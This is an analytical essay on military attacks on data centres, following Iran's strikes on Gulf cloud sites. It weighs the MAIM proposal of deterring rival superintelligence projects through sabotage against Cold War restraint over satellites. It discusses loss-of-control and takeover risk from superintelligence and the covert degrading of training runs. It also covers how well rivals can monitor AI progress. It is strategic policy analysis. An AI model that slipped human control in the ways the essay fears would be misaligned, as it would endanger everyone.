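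Opinions on the March strikes differed mainly because the facts were missing. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (*Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*, 2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian, so the attack was unlawful. Klonowska and Schmitt agreed that it was unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but thought there was too little public information for a definite judgment. The burden was on Iran to have good reason to think the sites were military, and it has published no evidence about these particular buildings, so the case against the strikes is stronger than the case for them.

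Even a careful attacker may struggle to find out what a data centre supports. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud companies themselves may not know everything a given centre is used for. Work can also move between sites. Governments can reduce the danger by keeping military and civilian computing in separate buildings, and the law requires them to take such precautions where feasible. But Hickey and colleagues note that cloud companies often separate the two only in software, on shared hardware.

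### What Iran did not hit

The known targets in the Gulf provided general cloud services. There is no public evidence that any attack struck a cluster training frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Such clusters link very large numbers of specialized chips, like those in Indiana. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022 to serve many kinds of customers. Some customers may have run AI models there, which is different from training a frontier model.

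In April Iran threatened to annihilate a larger AI project, Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and other companies. No strike on it is known. By September OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its share of the complex, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

The circumstances also differed from those that protected satellites during the Cold War. Iran is not known to have nuclear weapons and could not threaten the United States with destruction as the Soviet Union could. The loss of a cloud facility in Bahrain was unlikely to make Washington fear an imminent nuclear attack, whereas the loss of an early-warning satellite might have done so.

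The United States was also already bombing Iran before Iran hit the first data centre, and in July it was attacking every night. Iran therefore no longer had a peace with the United States to preserve, though it could still expect some retaliation for hitting Amazon.

Finally, the data centres belonged to an American company but stood in the UAE and Bahrain. Both countries hosted American bases, and Iran's bombardment had drawn them into their own armed conflict with Iran. Attacking the company's data centres there was easier, and probably less dangerous, than attacking one in the United States.

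## Whether restraint could extend to AI data centres

In 2026, Iran struck data centres that provided general cloud services, in a war that had already begun. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, discusses peacetime attacks on the clusters that train the most advanced AI. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, argued that the United States and China could keep each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence.

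### Sabotage as a deterrent

MAIM starts from the prospect of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a country with sole access to superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that could overcome even its rivals' nuclear forces. The country might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. No promise of good behavior would reassure its rivals, so they would have reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

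The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors preventing the development of superintelligence, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the original paper also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks as critical capabilities. A rival would start with covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI, giving the other side a chance to back down at each step.

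To keep this stable, governments would explain in advance what they would respond to and how. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals verify what the centres are doing. They would also avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival thinks they are preparing a bid for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of mutual sabotage may arise by default. It cites the ABM Treaty as a precedent because the treaty limited defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence.

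Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before an AI project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja describe such sabotage as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

This reverses the logic that helped to protect early-warning and reconnaissance satellites. Soviet leaders had some reason to want American warning satellites to work, whereas Chinese leaders would have reason to want an American training cluster to fail if MAIM's premises are right.

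### What a rival can see

For MAIM to work, each country must know roughly how far the other has progressed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubted that this was possible. A government can try to count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to respond, and it might come from any of a dozen or more laboratories.

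Arnold described two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake the stockpile for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a powerful new kind of model until it was too late.

In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published figures that support his point about counting chips. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally assumed more and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

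*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov said he might have to cut his estimate for one series of Claude models from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. He was less pessimistic about monitoring, because the most dangerous capabilities may still require 10²⁶ operations or more.

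Overestimates like these could lead a government to watch only the largest sites and miss a smaller cluster capable of training a very advanced model. An H100 chip might sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so 29,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The Amazon site in Indiana has 500,000 chips, though of a different type.

Computing power has also become harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the first stage of training used to account for 90 to 99 percent of the total. Developers now rely heavily on later stages and on other methods that official rules often leave out.

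Even people inside a company may not know how close it is to an intelligence recursion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had unusual access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information when deciding whether to recommend an attack.

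Companies could reveal more than satellites can see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest ways to audit that division. In their example, a company uses 66 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable, and 20 percent after agreeing to slow down. They think a company could cheat on a simple system of records, but that further checks could keep the error to about 6 percent. This would be accurate enough to tell the two cases apart, even though the company's data centres might look the same from orbit in both.

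Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to give countries a reason to accept inspections. MIRI had already called this reasoning circular, because a country would need inspections to see the activities that would trigger sabotage, but would have to threaten sabotage to get the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence could begin with each country's own capabilities and develop into shared verification. Even if they are right, the two countries would be most likely to misjudge each other in the early years, before inspections began.

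### Red lines and escalation

MIRI mainly objects that MAIM lacks a red line that rivals could monitor. By the time AIs are doing research on their own, a decisive advantage may be very close. A country could also approach that point in steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable and which the victim can usually see coming.

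Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence would take months to years, which is long enough to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Early, limited sabotage could show where the line is.

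The comparison with cyberattacks only partly answers the objection. A national blackout would be an obvious event, even if nobody knew in advance how severe it had to be. The automation of AI research is gradual, so people can disagree about whether anything decisive has happened. The Cold War limit on destroying satellites was easier to keep because both sides could usually tell when a satellite had broken up.

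MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A limit there would be easier to monitor but would delay many of AI's benefits. Anthropic's disclosure suggests the limit on computing power would have to be lower than many had assumed.

The critics also fear that sabotage would lead to war. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He expects each side to watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when nuclear peace depended on making a first strike pointless through the ability to retaliate, rather than on a constant threat to strike first.

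Wildeford and Delaney add that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore consider sabotage more dangerous than letting the United States take the lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that countries facing domination would be tempted to attack with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps would make uncontrolled escalation less likely. Their argument is strongest if governments already expect superintelligence to decide who dominates the world. If governments don't expect this, promoting MAIM could help persuade them of it.

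It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. MIRI's essay gives a participant's account of exercises in which players representing the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed development but never stopped it.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true:

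1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence (70 percent).
2. China would respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States would back down and not risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as described. The estimates are one analyst's judgment, but an outcome that depends on several fairly likely steps can still be unlikely.

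### Cold War conditions applied to training clusters

Writers on AI deterrence have mostly compared it with nuclear deterrence. The table's comparison with satellites is largely inferred from the Cold War record, and the last column shows where published arguments support part of it.

| Condition | Cold War satellites | AI training clusters | Basis for the AI column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benefit | Strong for monitoring and warning | Weak | Inference |
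| Link to nuclear war | Direct for early warning | Mainly through the way a rival attacks | Inference, with Wildeford and Delaney on cyberattacks |
| Equal vulnerability | No, the United States depended more on them | No, the United States has more to lose | Inference from Delaney |
| Self-harm | Strong for nuclear explosions | Weak for most attacks | Inference |
| Reach | Low orbits only | Single sites, but probably not a whole AI industry | Hendrycks and Khoja on sites, Mazarr on the industry |
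| Attribution | Fairly clear for destruction, poor for lasers and jamming | Fairly clear for missiles, poor for cyberattacks | Wildeford and Delaney on cyberattacks |
| Legal protection | Specific promises for monitoring satellites | General law only | Inference |

A training cluster gives a rival none of the reassurance that reconnaissance satellites provided. The rival's citizens may use the resulting models, but this would matter little to a government that expected those models to help disarm it. Both governments want to keep AI under human control and away from terrorists, which gives them a reason to cooperate on safety. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), however, the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI is also a reason to attack.

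**Link to nuclear war.** Losing a training cluster, unlike losing an early-warning satellite, would not blind a country to incoming missiles. But if the attacker used long-range missiles, the victim's warning satellites would detect them and could not tell whether they carried nuclear warheads. The danger of nuclear war would come more from the weapon than from the target, so it would discourage missile strikes much more than covert sabotage. A government that relied on AI to defend its nuclear forces might also see an attack on its AI as preparation for an attack on those forces.

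The United States and China are not equally vulnerable to attacks on data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union were not equally vulnerable to attacks on satellites. Delaney notes that China has less computing power than the United States, so the United States would probably lose more if each destroyed the other's training clusters. He thinks Russia has even more reason for sabotage, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. The Cold War shows that restraint can survive such an imbalance, but only when countries have other reasons for it.

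**Self-harm.** A nuclear explosion in orbit endangered the attacker's own satellites. Bombing a data centre on the ground does not damage the attacker's data centres, although it could disrupt companies and chip suppliers that both countries rely on. The exception is the most extreme attack on Delaney's list, a nuclear explosion high above the United States to destroy electronics across a wide area. Like Starfish Prime, it could also damage satellites, including the attacker's own.

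Distance protected early-warning satellites, but large data centres lack that protection and are fixed, conspicuous and hard to put underground. An entire AI industry is harder to disable than a single site. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Much of the rest was unsuitable for training frontier models or was in other countries, but some of it might replace destroyed clusters. However, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which makes the biggest sites more tempting targets.

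**Attribution.** Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage deters a country whoever carries it out. But mutual restraint does depend on knowing. If a training run failed for no clear reason, its owner might suspect a rival, as many in the Pentagon did during the laser scare of 1975. The Pentagon had time to investigate, but a government that thought its rival was weeks from superintelligence might not wait.

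No treaty protects AI training clusters in the way that monitoring satellites were protected from 1972. Under the law of armed conflict, the clusters are civilian objects unless they meet the test for a military objective, and the UN Charter generally prohibits armed attacks on another country's territory. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that sabotage would then be self-defense. They were responding to RAND analysts who had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

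This resembles the exception for "hostile acts" that the Soviet delegation wanted in the 1979 anti-satellite talks. It has the same weakness as long as each government decides for itself which AI projects threaten it. Both disputes also depend on how much warning a country would have.

The absence of direct war, the condition for restraint best supported by the Cold War record, also holds between the United States and China. MIRI asked in 2025 why the world had not already seen attempts to stop AI progress that went beyond export controls, such as threats or sabotage. One possible answer is that the two countries are at peace. Another, which is Mazarr's reading of their behavior, is that neither government yet fears a decisive defeat. In either case, the absence of known attacks would not by itself be evidence of tacit restraint.

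Restraint would be hardest to maintain when it mattered most. If a government believed a rival's superintelligence would soon end the balance between them, it would expect little future benefit from restraint and a large gain from attacking, much as it would on the eve of a nuclear war.

### A promise not to attack, and protection for monitoring

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem, but thinks further steps could build on them. He doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a single leap, and expects uneven progress that gives neither side complete dominance. He would therefore combine the promises with better intelligence, continued investment and protection against attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic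 Risk and Promoting Stability*, by two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also draws on the Cold War to recommend making the AI industry more resilient.

Mazarr's advice to protect AI facilities by hiding and dispersing them conflicts with the need for reassurance, because a rival would find it harder to trust a promise about facilities it could not see. The 1972 arms agreements dealt with a similar problem by prohibiting deliberate concealment that interfered with verification.

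The systems that monitor AI projects may therefore be a closer parallel to Cold War satellites than the projects themselves. This is an inference from the 1972 agreements, not part of Mazarr's proposal. Satellites can photograph new data centres and detect the heat they give off. If one stopped working, its owner might fear that a rival was hiding a bid for dominance, much as it might fear a missile attack after losing an early-warning satellite. Both sides could benefit from leaving such satellites alone, even if neither trusted the other's AI.

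Arnold points out that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly agreed to tolerate some of each other's spying. He leaves open whether the United States and China would do the same, because a spy who monitors a laboratory's progress can also steal its methods. Satellites avoid most of that problem, since a picture of a roof reveals few secrets. For the same reason, satellites cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to develop a new model.

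A non-interference clause for AI could cover satellites and any instruments that both sides agreed to install in data centres. It could also protect the technology for verifying chip locations and the AI-assisted inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja mention. The 1972 promises depended on treaties that both countries wanted to verify, so a similar promise would probably need an agreement on AI first. Negotiators would also have almost nothing to build on, because New START's non-interference clause has lapsed and never bound China.

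The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents suggests a more modest step. Governments could promise to use a hot line if a major AI cluster failed in a way that looked like sabotage. This could give them time to look for an ordinary fault.

### AI for nuclear warning and data centres in orbit

A data centre that processed data from early-warning satellites would have a much stronger claim to protection than one that trained commercial models. Disabling it could leave its owner unsure whether missiles were on the way, so a rival that feared nuclear war would have reason to spare it. The 1971 agreement's duty to report interference might already cover such a site in the United States or Russia, but the agreement does not bind China.

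If a data centre both supported a warning system and trained frontier models, a rival might hesitate to attack it, or might attack the training cluster and disable the warning system by accident. A government could put the two together to protect its AI. Separate sites would make it clearer which function is protected and what an attack would do.

Some companies plan to move AI computing into space. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for solar-powered satellites carrying its AI chips. One example design has 81 satellites in a cluster about 2 km across, at an altitude of around 650 km. That altitude is well within the range of heights at which China and the Soviet Union demonstrated their anti-satellite weapons.

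Some of the physical reasons for Cold War restraint would apply again to data centres in orbit. Destroying one satellite in a tightly clustered data centre could endanger the rest, and the debris could threaten the attacker's own spacecraft. A nuclear explosion would do wider damage. The Outer Space Treaty's duty to consult before harmful interference would also apply.

But an attacker could disable an orbital data centre without striking another country's territory or killing anyone, which might make the decision to attack easier. It could also avoid creating debris by using jamming or a laser. And if the data centre were training a model that a rival feared, putting the data centre in orbit would not reduce that fear.
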